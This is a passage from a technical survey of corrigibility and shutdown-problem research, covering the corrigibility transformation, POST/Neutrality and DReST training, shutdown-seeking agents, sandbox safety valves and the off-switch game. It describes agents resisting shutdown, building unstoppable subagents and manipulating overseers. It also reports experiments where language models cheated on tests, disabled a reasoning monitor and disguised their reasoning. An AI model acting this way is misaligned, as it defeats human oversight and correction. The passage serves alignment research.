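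The bound grows quickly because Nayebi divides the error by the discount factor once for every round that has passed. With a discount factor below 1/9, the bound for the tenth round multiplies the error by more than 9⁹, or about 387 million, so it is useful only if the errors are almost zero. If there are no errors, the chance of failure is zero in every round.

Nayebi also models a gradual loss of human control with a meter that runs from 0 to 1. For an assistant that behaves safely over ten rounds, the theorem guarantees only that the chance of the meter passing 0.9 is at most 96%. The many-round guarantee of good results is even weaker, because it requires the lowest expected task reward to be at least as high as the highest possible one.

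### No general test for corrigibility

Somebody might hack the assistant and replace its five utilities, and Nayebi proves that no algorithm can always determine, for every possible agent and its surroundings, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses the halting problem, which is to decide whether a computer program will eventually stop. Turing showed that no algorithm can solve this problem in general. For any program, one can build an agent that runs it and misbehaves if and only if the program stops, so a perfect test for misbehaviour would also solve the halting problem.

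This rules out a general method for checking whether any given agent is safe, but it may still be possible to prove that a particular agent is safe, as Holtman and Nayebi try to do for their own designs. Nayebi suggests checking agents over a fixed number of steps instead, by running them repeatedly and counting violations. Safety here means no chance of a violation within those steps, but the test passes an agent if its estimated violation rate is below one quarter, so an agent that misbehaved in one run out of ten would usually pass.

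### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

The corrigibility transformation, which Hudson presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, takes a different route. It covers shutdown and any other change of goal that people request through a designated channel. Holtman compensates the agent when a request arrives. Hudson instead changes how the agent scores each action beforehand, so that it never expects to lose anything by accepting a request. The construction has four steps:

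1. Give the agent two versions of every action, one that refuses any request received during the action and one that accepts it.
2. For each action, predict the total future reward under the original goal if the agent refused all requests and went on pursuing that goal.
3. Pay the agent this predicted amount as soon as it chooses the action, whether it refuses or accepts, plus a small bonus for accepting.
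4. Make the agent care only about this immediate payment.

Hudson illustrates the method with a robot that must cross a tile where it may receive a shutdown request. A button off the direct path disables the requests. Suppose the direct path is worth 10 if the robot refuses requests and 5 if it accepts them, and the detour to the button is worth 8. The robot takes the detour if it cannot refuse requests, but if it can, it takes the direct path and refuses. After the transformation, the direct path is worth 10 and the detour 8, with a bonus of 0.1 for accepting in either case, so the robot goes straight to the target and accepts any request.

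Because the agent can refuse shutdown requests at no loss to itself, it would waste effort by preventing them in other ways, even ways the designers never thought of. The compensation then removes its reason to refuse. The agent receives this compensation before it acts, so it also gains nothing by tampering with how its rewards are calculated.

In the coin case, the arm makes no difference to an agent that refuses requests, so both choices yield a utility of 5, as under D5*. Hudson notes that the transformation does not discourage the agent from preventing requests when it loses no utility by doing so. Designers must therefore ensure that the agent loses at least a little utility by disrupting the channel, as Holtman also recommends.

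The prediction can also go wrong in the way Taylor described for causal indifference. If people would use force against an agent that refused their request, the predicted reward for refusing drops, and preventing the request may bring more reward. The agent would then have a reason to persuade people not to make the request, even though it would have accepted it.

The basic transformation fails in the machinery case, because an agent that could refuse every request would get more reward from unstoppable machinery (101) than from stoppable machinery (100). To meet D4, Hudson lets the agent refuse requests on behalf of the agents it creates, and subtracts a penalty for creating any agent that resists correction. The penalty must exceed the largest possible difference in reward between two actions. If rewards range from 0 to 101, a penalty of 102 reduces the reward for unstoppable machinery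 to −1.

This assumes that designers know which actions create such agents. Hudson leaves a full definition to later work and suggests, for now, counting actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. Writing ordinary control software for a crane would not count, so the agent could still leave out the halting routine.

### What "without sacrificing performance" means

Hudson proves that, until somebody requests an update, the transformed agent does as well by the original goal as an agent that has that goal and can already refuse updates without using resources. The theorem does not count the loss after the agent accepts shutdown, when it may achieve nothing more. Hudson adds that the transformed agent may do better than an ordinary agent, which may use up resources on preventing updates.

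The theorem also requires that the original goal place no value on which goal the agent has, and that the same action lead to the same results whichever goal the agent has. The second condition may fail because people may treat an agent differently if they know it accepts correction. Hudson expects this to help the transformed agent, since people are more likely to cooperate with it. A further result shows that if the agent keeps its goal throughout, no other corrigible goal serves the original goal better.

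In practice, a neural network would have to learn the predictions. During training, Hudson would have the accepting version of each action accept with a probability that decreases as training goes on, so that the network can also learn what happens after a refusal. When no request arrives, both versions of an action have the same results, so the network can learn about both from either one.

### Gridworlds and language models

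Hudson tested the transformation in two gridworlds, simple simulated environments made of tiles. In one, the agent was meant to disable an unauthorized source of shutdown signals and leave the authorized one working. Transformed agents usually did this, but agents trained in the standard way, agents given extra rewards for updates, and agents required to accept updates almost never did.

The other gridworld rewarded the agent for picking ripe and unripe fruit. If it picked unripe fruit under supervision, it received an update that made it avoid unripe fruit. The transformed agent came closest to the behaviour of an agent trained without updates. A large reward for accepting updates worked almost as well, but agents with that reward often ignored ripe fruit next to them and looked for supervised fruit to trigger the update. The 2015 agent had the same fault when its shutdown reward was too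 high.

A third experiment used the language models Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo. They had to write code that passed a set of tests, which was possible only by exploiting flaws in the tests. Hudson told them that another model would read their reasoning and shut them down if it found they intended to cheat. The baseline prompt mentioned no way to disable this monitor. A second prompt did, and a third gave the models the transformed version of the goal.

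| Average over the three models | Baseline | Told they could disable the monitor | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated on the tests | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Caught when they cheated | 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Disabled the monitor | 0.0% | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to disguise their reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

The models cheated about as often with the transformed goal as without it. This is expected, because the method keeps the original goal and changes only how the agent responds to oversight. But the experiment changed the prompt and did not train the models, so it shows only that these models can follow a description of the transformed goal. Hudson expects training on that goal to produce more robust behaviour, but has not yet tested this with language models.

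## What is gained by giving up complete preferences?

An agent with incomplete preferences can pursue its task well and still have no preference about when it shuts down, even if it could achieve much more by running longer. Thornley's Second Theorem shows that an agent with complete preferences can rarely do this. Thornley proposes training agents to lack this preference so that they have no reason to give anything up to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button. Such an agent also ignores the likelihood of a press when it plans its work, which weakens D5. It may still build unstoppable machinery.

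### Indifference and preferential gaps

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) defines preferences by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X when offered the two, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. If it is indifferent, any improvement to either option settles the choice. Somebody indifferent between two $10 vouchers will always take the first if its value rises to $11. If the agent has a preferential gap, an improvement may leave the choice open. In Thornley's example, a customer picks at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still does so the next day when the mint comes with chocolate chips. The chips are an improvement, since the customer always takes mint with chips over plain mint when the pistachio runs out.

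In the following table, A+ is a slightly better version of A.

| Choice | Agent indifferent between A and B | Agent with a preferential gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | Random | Random |
| A+ or A | A+ | A+ |
| A+ or B | A+ | Random |

Assigning each option a single utility number cannot represent the last column. If pistachio and plain mint both have a utility of 5, mint with chips must have more than 5, and the customer would always choose it over pistachio. Completeness, one of the conditions in Thornley's theorem, rules out such gaps.

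Adding raisins to the mint would close the customer's preferential gap and make pistachio the regular choice. Thornley's proposal requires gaps that remain however much either option is improved or worsened.

### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley calls a possible run of the agent, from start to shutdown, a trajectory. The proposal is to train agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST:

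1. The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories that have the same length.
2. It has no preference between any two trajectories that have different lengths.

Under POST, the fact-finding agent lacks a preference in all 36 pairs of a short run and a long run, compared with at most 6 if its preferences were complete. These pairs include the choice between a short run with no facts and a long run with five. The agent still prefers five facts to four when the runs are equally long, so it has a reason to work.

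Thornley presents POST as a third line of defence, after training agents to do what people want and training them never to resist shutdown. The first two depend on complicated human judgments. For example, manipulating the user to avoid shutdown counts as resistance, but satisfying the user to avoid it does not. POST depends only on how long the agent runs, which trainers can observe. It should therefore work even if the agent's other preferences are badly wrong, such as caring only about paperclips.

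### When the shutdown time is uncertain

If the agent had to choose between a guaranteed short run and a guaranteed long run, it would choose at random, so it would sometimes resist shutdown. Thornley replies that a competent agent never faces this choice in the wider world, because it assigns some probability to every shutdown time whatever it does. If it assigned zero probability to a shutdown time, no later evidence could change its mind, and it would accept ruinous bets against shutdown at that time. Allowing shutdown may make an early stop 99% likely and resisting may make it 1% likely, but early and late stops remain possible either way.

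POST does not determine how to choose between such actions, so Thornley adds the condition that an agent lacking a preference between several outcomes will not spend resources to make one of them more likely. For example, if an ice-cream shop spins a wheel to decide which free flavour a customer gets, a customer with no preference between the flavours will not pay the server a dollar to bias the wheel. Thornley expects ordinary training to produce this behaviour. Trainers do not mind if a coffee-fetching robot chooses at random between two identical cups, but they would penalize it for spending their money to bribe the barista for the cup on the right.

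Together with POST, this condition leads to a rule that Thornley calls Neutrality. The agent chooses one action over another if the first is at least as good given each possible shutdown time and better given at least one, regardless of how probable each time is. In Thornley's example, an agent that values only paperclips can allow shutdown or use one paperclip's worth of resources to resist.

| Action | Chance of stopping early | Paperclips if it stops early | Paperclips if it stops late | Average |
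|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes the average number of paperclips resists shutdown, but a neutral agent allows it, because resisting would leave it with one fewer paperclip whether it stops early or late. For the same reason, a neutral agent would not give up a paperclip to make stopping early more likely.

The proposal needs the condition that the agent won't give anything up to shift the odds between shutdown times, because every realistic choice is between actions that leave the same shutdown times possible, and POST alone permits any preference between such actions. It therefore relies on training the agent to choose randomly between outcomes that are certain, and on that training generalizing to this condition.

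### When Neutrality does not protect the button

Neutrality prevents interference only if the agent has an alternative to interfering that is at least as good given each shutdown time and better given at least one. Thornley thinks it almost always does, because resisting takes time, energy and computing power that the agent could use for its task. One exception is accidental interference, where the agent may build a paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button because the site is convenient, just as the 2015 agent may take copper from the button's wiring. Thornley recommends giving people several ways to shut the agent down, so that the agent is very unlikely to block them all by chance.

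Another exception arises when the agent treats its shutdown time as evidence. Suppose it would see successful resistance as a sign of its power, and so expect to make 10 paperclips if it resisted and stopped late. Resisting then yields 0 paperclips if it stops early and 10 if it stops late, while allowing shutdown yields 1 and 3. Neither action is better in both cases, so Neutrality does not determine which one the agent chooses. Thornley expects such an agent to resist only feebly, because success with little effort would be even stronger evidence of power. In the example, a feeble attempt raises the chance of a late stop only from 0.1 to 0.1001.

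This reply does not help in the coin case. Suppose the agent receives the 10 units for heads only if it is still running after the coin lands. Given no press, watching the coin is worth 5 and building the arm is worth 10, because the arm presses the button after every tails. Given a press, both are worth 0. If building the arm uses no resources, Neutrality requires the agent to build it. The agent then violates D3 and, like the 2015 agent, manages the news. Building the arm takes only a small effort, since even a tiny arm can press the button reliably.

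The result changes if the agent receives the 10 units for heads whether or not it is still running. The arm then lowers the average payoff given a press from 5 units to almost 0, so Neutrality no longer gives the agent a reason to build it.

### How the proposal weakens D5

Neutrality also doesn't settle many ordinary decisions. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can exploit an opportunity and earn its user $1 at the first step, or invest and earn $3 at the second step if it is still running. The better choice depends on when the agent stops.

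Thornley therefore derives a stronger rule, Neutrality+, using further conditions such as Transitivity. For each action, the agent calculates the expected utility given each possible shutdown time and adds these amounts. It then chooses the action with the highest total. If a dollar counts equally in short and long runs, exploiting scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

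If the investment paid only $1.50, it would score 1.5 and the agent would exploit, even with a 99% chance of running long enough to collect. On average, exploiting would actually pay $1 and investing about $1.49. A base agent or an agent with a dead button would invest, so Neutrality+ falls short of both D5 and D5*.

Designers can give longer runs more weight by training the agent to be indifferent between suitably chosen gambles. If the longer run counts three times as much, exploiting scores 1 + 3 = 4 and investing scores 4.5. But the real chance of a button press does not determine the weights, so designers have to choose them, as in Taylor's causal indifference.

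In the courier problem, Neutrality+ with equal weights gives 1.0 for NN and SS and 0.8 for NS and SN, so the agent bets on whichever country the courier visits, even though the visit makes that country likely to lose. The agent satisfies weak indifference but violates sane pure bets in both steps that use that condition.

Thorstad compares this reasoning to that of a tax dodger. People who go to jail for not paying their taxes would be no better off if they had paid and still gone to jail, and people who stay out of jail have more money if they didn't pay. Not paying therefore looks better in both cases, but it also makes jail more likely. In a similar example from Thornley, a driver can pay $10 to protect a parked car from vandals. The driver should pay because they would rather lose $10 than have a broken windscreen, but a POST agent has no corresponding preference for a longer run.

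This reply shows that the agent is acting consistently with its own preferences, but Thorstad is concerned about its users, who often want it to run longer so it can do more useful work. Thorstad calls the lost performance a "safety tax" and argues that designers should establish how serious shutdown resistance is before they accept the tax.

### Can a series of trades exploit the agent?

The usual objection to incomplete preferences is that they expose an agent to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Suppose the ice-cream customer has mint with chips, and somebody offers to exchange it for pistachio. The customer has no preference between the two, so may accept, and may then trade the pistachio for plain mint for the same reason. A customer who accepts each offer half the time has a 1 in 4 chance of ending up with plain mint, which is worse than mint with chips. A capable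 agent might foresee such losses and complete its preferences to avoid them, which would undo the proposal.

Thornley replies that an agent can avoid the loss by making a plan and keeping to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. For example, the customer could plan never to accept anything worse than an option already given up. After trading away mint with chips, the customer would refuse plain mint but could still accept other flavours.

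Some philosophers consider resolute choice irrational, because a choice between two options should not depend on what happened earlier. Thornley answers that designers need to know only whether an agent can behave this way, and it clearly can. This is a good reply to the claim that incomplete preferences must become complete, but designers would still have to train the agent to make plans and keep to them.

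The objection is also weaker if the agent follows Neutrality+, under which it ranks all actions that leave the same shutdown times possible. If Thornley is right that a competent agent faces only such choices in the wider world, then its preferences there are complete, and it never faces anything like the ice-cream trades.

People could still exploit the agent by betting with it about its own shutdown. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an early press, and somebody offers the agent a bet that pays it 2 if the press comes and takes 1 if it does not. Under Neutrality+ with equal weights, the agent values the bet at 2 − 1 = 1 and accepts. On average, it loses 0.97, since 0.02 − 0.99 = −0.97. Resolute choice would not prevent this loss, because the agent prefers to take the bet.

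### The machinery case

POST does not give an agent a reason to build machinery that people can stop. Suppose that any press of the shutdown button would come halfway through the construction project. Under U_N, stoppable machinery is worth 50 if the press comes and 100 if it does not. Unstoppable machinery saves 1 unit in either case, so it is worth 51 or 101. Unstoppable machinery is therefore better given each shutdown time, so Neutrality requires the agent to build it. The damage the machinery does after the press does not count, because the agent has no U_S.

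Designers could train the agent to include this damage in its preferences between short runs. Unstoppable machinery would then be worth 51 − 1,000 = −949 if the button were pressed. With equal weights, its total under Neutrality+ would be −949 + 101 = −848, compared with 50 + 100 = 150 for stoppable machinery, so the agent would build the stoppable kind. Unlike an agent with the plain mixture of U_N and U_S, the neutral agent would not accept a loss to prevent the press, because the loss would leave it worse off with or without a press.

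This solution requires designers to give the agent the right preferences about its machinery, but POST was supposed to keep the agent safe even if they failed.

Thornley has a different answer for new AI agents. A neutral agent can copy its own parameters, and the copies will also be neutral. Creating a capable agent that lacks Neutrality would probably require a new training process, and the original agent would then have to solve its own alignment problem. People could also watch for such projects more easily than for every possible form of shutdown resistance. A neutral agent would not give up anything to hide the work from them if hiding it changed only the chance of shutdown.

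These considerations make some violations of D4 less likely but do not rule them out. In the comments on *Towards shutdownable agents*, a forum post about training such agents, a defender of the proposal concedes that POST alone gives no guarantee about subagents. The agent would create a subagent if doing so looked good enough given each possible shutdown time. The argument about copying also does not apply to a crane's control software, which the agent can write without training anything and without including a halting routine.

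### Rewarding variety in shutdown times

To train an agent to satisfy POST, researchers must teach it to choose its shutdown time at random and then do its task as well as possible in the time available. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman et al., 2024) introduced a reward function that does this, Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agent runs many times through the same environment and gets less reward each time it repeats a trajectory length. It cannot see or remember the lengths it chose before, so it cannot alternate between them and has to choose at random.

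The environments are gridworlds in which the agent collects coins before it shuts down. One tile delays shutdown if the agent steps on it. On the i-th run, a coin of value c earns

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length.

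Suppose the agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run or a coin worth 4 in a long one. Dividing by m makes either coin worth 1 before the discount. If λ is 0.9 and the agent chose the long run first, it earns 0.9^0.5 ≈ 0.95 for a second long run or 0.9^−0.5 ≈ 1.05 for a short one. If it chose the long run every time, it would earn only about 0.20 for the 32nd. Thornley and colleagues proved that a policy maximizing this reward over more than one run chooses evenly between the lengths and collects as much as possible in each.

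Their first experiments used simple agents in a single gridworld. The agents learned to vary their shutdown times while collecting coins effectively, but the results did not show whether this behaviour would carry over to new environments.

### Results in new gridworlds

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 others. They used two standard reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and A2C, and compared DReST agents with default agents whose reward was the value of the coins.

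Neutrality here is the entropy of the agent's choice between lengths. With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. The DReST agents scored 0.75 with PPO and 0.77 with A2C. An agent that chose one length about 78% of the time in every gridworld would score about the same. The default agents scored much lower because they usually chose one length with high probability.

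Usefulness was the share of the available coin value that an agent collected, given the length it chose. The DReST agents scored about 0.74 with both PPO and A2C, 11% higher than the default agents with PPO and 18% higher with A2C. The default agents did better in the training gridworlds, so Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choices kept the DReST agents from overfitting to those gridworlds.

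This measure of usefulness leaves out the loss that Thorstad describes. In the example with coins worth 2 and 4, an agent that always delays shutdown collects 4 per run and one that delays half the time collects 3 on average, but both have a usefulness of 1. If the larger coin were worth 400, they would average 400 and 201 and still have the same usefulness. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that total coins collected would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness. They use the narrower measure because an agent that maximized the total would prefer longer runs.

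### Results with language models

The April version of the study also reports training a language model on written descriptions of gridworld choices. The forum post *Towards shutdownable agents* reports revised experiments with two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These were trained on 2,048 prompts drawn from 40 kinds of task and tested on other kinds. Each prompt offered two short runs and two long runs, with one good and one bad run of each length. After training, both models chose the good short run and the good long run almost equally often and hardly ever chose a bad one.

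A harder test measured whether this training would make the models neutral when the shutdown time was uncertain, which they had not practised. In 500 prompts, a model could make a longer run more likely by accepting a lower score for each possible shutdown time. As in the paperclip example, doing so raised the average score.

| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
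| Average probability of choosing a long run | 0.995 | 0.487 | 0.789 | 0.502 |
| Average probability of paying for a longer run | 0.620 | 0.297 | 0.418 | 0.227 |
| Share of prompts in which paying was the likeliest choice | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0.0% |

In the second row, Qwen moved from above 0.5 to well below it, and Llama moved further from it. Increased randomness alone does not explain these changes, because it would have moved both models towards 0.5. The results therefore support Thornley's prediction that training for POST makes agents more neutral under uncertainty.

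But Neutrality requires the agent never to pay, and both models still had a substantial probability of paying. If Qwen sampled its answers and had a 0.297 probability of paying on each of ten independent occasions, it would have about a 97% chance of paying at least once. Always choosing the most likely answer would nearly eliminate payments on these prompts, but POST requires the model to choose its shutdown time at random, and it would no longer do so.

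Control tests showed that the two trained models had learned somewhat different rules. When influencing shutdown improved the score for every possible shutdown time, Qwen favoured it, as Neutrality requires. Llama was still reluctant to do so, and seems to have learned partly to avoid anything that changes the shutdown time. This may be safer in some situations, but it is not the preference structure that Thornley's argument uses.

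In an earlier experiment, the smaller Llama-3.2-3B was told explicitly in its prompts that it could run for longer by influencing a human overseer. Training reduced the rate at which it did so from 91% to 47%.

The language-model experiments compare each model before and after DReST training, but not with a model trained on the same prompts with an ordinary reward. Some of the changes could therefore come from practising the task rather than from DReST. The prompts also state the options and scores directly, whereas an agent in the wider world would have to discover how to influence its shutdown. The forum post proposes tests with agents that operate computers and websites. POST could serve as a third line of defence only if it is easier to train reliably than good values or an aversion to resisting shutdown, and the post leaves open whether it is.

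## What if the agent may seek shutdown, or may judge the command first?

Two proposals deliberately give up part of the 2015 list. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) drops D3 and gives the agent the goal of being shut down, so the agent may misbehave if that is the easiest way to get stopped. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes D1 depend on the agent's beliefs. The agent obeys a command because the command is evidence of what people want, so it obeys only while its beliefs about people are roughly right.

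### Shutdown as the only goal

Goldstein and Robinson propose an agent whose only final goal is to be shut down. If it had free access to an off-button, it would press the button at once and do no work. Its operators therefore put obstacles in the way and remove them once it has completed its tasks, so that useful work is its easiest route to shutdown.

In one example, the operators fear that the agent will learn to hack, so they lock the off-button in a safe that opens only to someone who can crack a cryptographic code. An agent that learns to hack opens the safe and turns itself off, while one that cannot hack earns access by doing what people ask. Operators who worry about internet access could put the shutdown instructions on a website.

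Goldstein and Robinson claim three benefits. The first is that shutdown is easier to specify than a goal such as human flourishing. Designers could define shutdown as computing use below some threshold, and trainers could put a button in the training environment and reward the agent for pressing it. The same goal would work for any job.

Training could still go wrong, since the agent might come to value the button itself, disconnect it, and keep pressing it. Goldstein and Robinson suggest building in the goal of shutdown more deeply by making all rewards negative. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves that agents of a certain idealized kind seek death when their rewards are negative and avoid it when their rewards are positive, because death counts as a state with zero reward. For example, an agent that expects a reward of −1 at each of 100 further steps does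 better by stopping now.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes another difficulty. People tend to approve of progress towards a goal, and a learned reward function may reward that progress for its own sake. Suppose that pressing the shutdown button earns 20 and each step towards it earns 1. An agent that can walk back and forth earns more from 21 steps towards the button than from pressing it, so it stays on. Marklund and colleagues prove their result for a simple three-state model and only sketch the shutdown case, but their work suggests that a goal can be easy to define and still hard to train.

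The second claimed benefit is that a shutdown-seeking agent avoids what Goldstein and Robinson call entrenchment. An agent whose goal is to make a thousand paperclips can never be quite certain that it has succeeded, so it may keep counting them, or making more, until it competes with people for resources. An agent whose goal is to shut down can't keep checking once it has succeeded, and it can't wrongly believe that it has shut down, because it would have to be running to believe anything.

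Any entrenchment would have to come before the agent tries to get itself shut down. An agent that expected only one chance might try to disempower people first, though Goldstein and Robinson think a simple attempt would be more reliable. They also warn that the risks depend on what the agent takes shutdown to mean. If it seeks only a temporary shutdown, it may set up defences to protect itself while it is off. If it regards its copies as parts of itself, it may try to destroy them all, along with much else.

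The third benefit is a tripwire: an agent that develops a dangerous ability uses it to shut itself down, so people don't have to detect the ability. This protection fails if the agent has learned some other goal and behaves well only while people are testing it. Goldstein and Robinson also concede that their agent may not be corrigible in the wider sense, because it could resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal.

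### Would the agent misbehave to get itself stopped?

Soares and colleagues had warned that an agent with a high enough shutdown reward might do harm so that its programmers press the button. Suppose the agent cares only about its chance of shutdown. If honest work gives it a 0.9 chance and producing something alarming gives it a 0.99 chance, it will produce something alarming.

Goldstein and Robinson treat this as a problem of designing the obstacles. In their example, an agent meant to draw cute animals draws disturbing pictures instead. The operators turn it off, adjust its surroundings and restart it, so the failure is safe. One adjustment is a "slow shutdown", which cuts the agent's computing power until it is too weak to manipulate anyone, without turning it off completely. If the agent values that state at half of a full shutdown, misbehaving is worth 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495, and honest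 work is worth more.

This answer requires the operators to leave the agent almost, but not completely, off. If they shut it down fully a week later, an agent that doesn't mind waiting has lost nothing by misbehaving. The answer is also in tension with another of their suggestions, that people who notice an agent trying to disempower them could let it shut down at once. That may be sensible in an emergency, but an agent that expects it has a reason to create the emergency. And a failure is safe only if the harm is small. Disturbing pictures are a mild case, but an agent in charge of cranes could do much worse before anybody reached the button.

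As a fallback, Goldstein and Robinson suggest using shutdown-seeking agents only during development, to test the process, and giving deployed agents ordinary goals. Deployed agents would have no reason to provoke a shutdown, but they would also have no tripwire, and the original shutdown problem would return.

D4 is also doubtful. In the machinery case, suppose the operators have promised to shut the agent down when the building is finished. Unstoppable machinery saves a little time, so an agent that prefers an earlier shutdown builds it. Goldstein and Robinson expect a shutdown-seeking agent to make its subagents safe, because it faces the same risk from them that people face from it. But the machinery does its damage after the agent has shut down, when nothing can affect the agent's goal any more.

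### Conitzer's safety valves

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, also gives the agent a task. The agent's primary goal is to shut down, and its secondary goal is to help its users for as long as it cannot. It runs inside two nested sandboxes, software enclosures that limit what it can reach. Designers make the outer sandbox as strong as they can. They make the inner one weak enough that an agent with any ability that worries them could break out, and they put a simple, fast off-button between the two sandboxes.

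A public website could be one way for the agent to shut itself down, with a single visit being enough. An agent that gained unrestricted web access could then shut itself down immediately and would have no need to use the access for anything else. An agent without that access would continue its task.

Conitzer applies the same idea to manipulation. If an agent can manipulate people but cannot leave the inner sandbox, the inner sandbox is too strong. Designers could add an exit that opens when the agent solves puzzles about what other people think, and make the puzzles easier than manipulating a real person. The website might even be enough, since a skilled manipulator could talk somebody into visiting it. Unlike Goldstein and Robinson, who reduce what an agent gains from misbehaviour, Conitzer gives a capable agent a quicker way out.

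The exits help more against skilled manipulation than against crude misbehaviour. An agent needs little insight to learn that people switch off a machine that ruins their work, and it could learn this long before it can solve the puzzles. If designers ranked a shutdown by alarmed operators below doing the task, the agent would have a reason to keep the operators from pressing the button, which violates D2.

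The agent may also stop itself in some terrible way, such as blowing up the world. If its only goal is to stop, it may not use the button, and if its only goal is to press the button, it may find a way to press it and keep running. Conitzer therefore suggests giving it the goal of pressing the button and thereby shutting down, and telling it to do this quickly and with little effect on its surroundings. Specifying "little effect" is itself an unsolved problem.

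Conitzer states an informal theorem to make the assumptions explicit. Suppose, to simplify, that a single number measures an AI's ability to hack, and that 8 is dangerous. The theorem needs four things:

1. Some lower level, say 5, is enough to leave the inner sandbox.
2. Developers test an AI between those levels, say at 6, before they try a stronger one.
3. That AI leaves at once and presses the button.
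4. The developers then stop building stronger AIs.

If all four assumptions hold for every dangerous ability, nobody ever builds a dangerous AI. The proof takes only a few lines because the assumptions already contain nearly all of the conclusion. A jump from 4 to 9 violates the second assumption. The fourth depends on how people respond to a shutdown. They might strengthen the inner sandbox until the agent goes back to work, then do the same with the next model.

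Even a well-behaved agent could cause trouble if it found an exit after people had depended on it for years. Conitzer therefore recommends exits that an agent finds either immediately or never, which would also limit the time it wastes looking for them. Conitzer offers the method as a failsafe to add to other safety measures, and warns against treating it as permission to build more powerful systems.

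### The off-switch game

Conitzer's design partly responds to the worry that people will misjudge when an AI should stop, or will not act on their judgment. The off-switch game relies on people's judgment being good. Its two players are a human and a robot that tries to maximize the human's utility but is unsure what that is. The robot is considering one action and has the same three choices as Nayebi's assistant: bypass the off-switch and act at once, wait for the human's decision, or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

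Suppose the action is worth +10 or −10 to the human, with equal chances, and only the human knows which. Acting at once is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0, the same as switching off. If the robot waits, the human allows the action when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The robot therefore gains 5 by waiting and not disabling its off-switch.

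The robot gains from waiting only because the human's decision carries information. If lightning hit the switch half the time, waiting would just cancel half of the robot's actions, and the robot could always do at least as well by choosing for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast their robot, which can strictly prefer to keep the switch working, with the 2015 agent, which is at best indifferent because it doesn't treat a press as evidence about its own utility function.

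In general, the gain from waiting is

E[(chance that the human allows the action) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where U is the value of the action to the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this is never negative if the human is perfectly rational, and that it is positive if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

### How confidence and mistakes reduce the gain

Now suppose the robot has evidence that the action is probably good, and the human sometimes makes the wrong decision. The table gives the gain from waiting, compared with the robot's best alternative.

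| Robot's estimate that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Gain, human never wrong | Gain, human wrong 5% of the time | Gain, human wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 90% | 8 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −1.9 |

In this example, the robot waits as long as the human is less likely than the robot to be wrong. A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting, even for a perfect human, and it bypasses a human who makes any mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so the car should not offer the toddler an off-switch.

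Their own model of mistakes is more realistic than a fixed rate, because the human errs mostly when little is at stake. The chance that the human allows an action worth U is 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β at 4.55, the human is wrong about 10% of the time when the stakes are +10 or −10 and about 45% of the time when they are +1 or −1. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain becomes

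σ² × (average sensitivity of the human's decision to U) − |μ| × (chance that the human overrides the robot's best guess)

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would lose if the overrides were random.

Designers cannot simply make the robot very uncertain. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 90%, but they build the robot to believe 50%. The robot then waits for a human who is wrong 20% of the time, even though at 90% waiting is worth 7 and acting is worth 8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that this loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from.

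With the same numbers, suppose the robot starts at 90% and a human who errs 20% of the time tells it to stop. The command lowers its estimate only to 0.18/0.26, or about 69%, so acting is still worth about 3.8. If the robot could choose again at this point, it would carry on, violating D1.

The game does better than most designs in the machinery case. Suppose the robot assigns probability p to the project being harmful and expects people to press the button exactly when it is. The robot then builds stoppable machinery if p is above 1/1,001, the same threshold as for the plain mixture of U_N and U_S. But here p measures the robot's own doubt about the project, so a robot overconfident enough to put p below that threshold builds machinery that nobody can stop.

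### When the human knows less, or the robot can ask elsewhere

The human in the original game knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, a human wants to delete some files and knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The robot knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

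| Human sees | Robot sees legacy code | Robot sees modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

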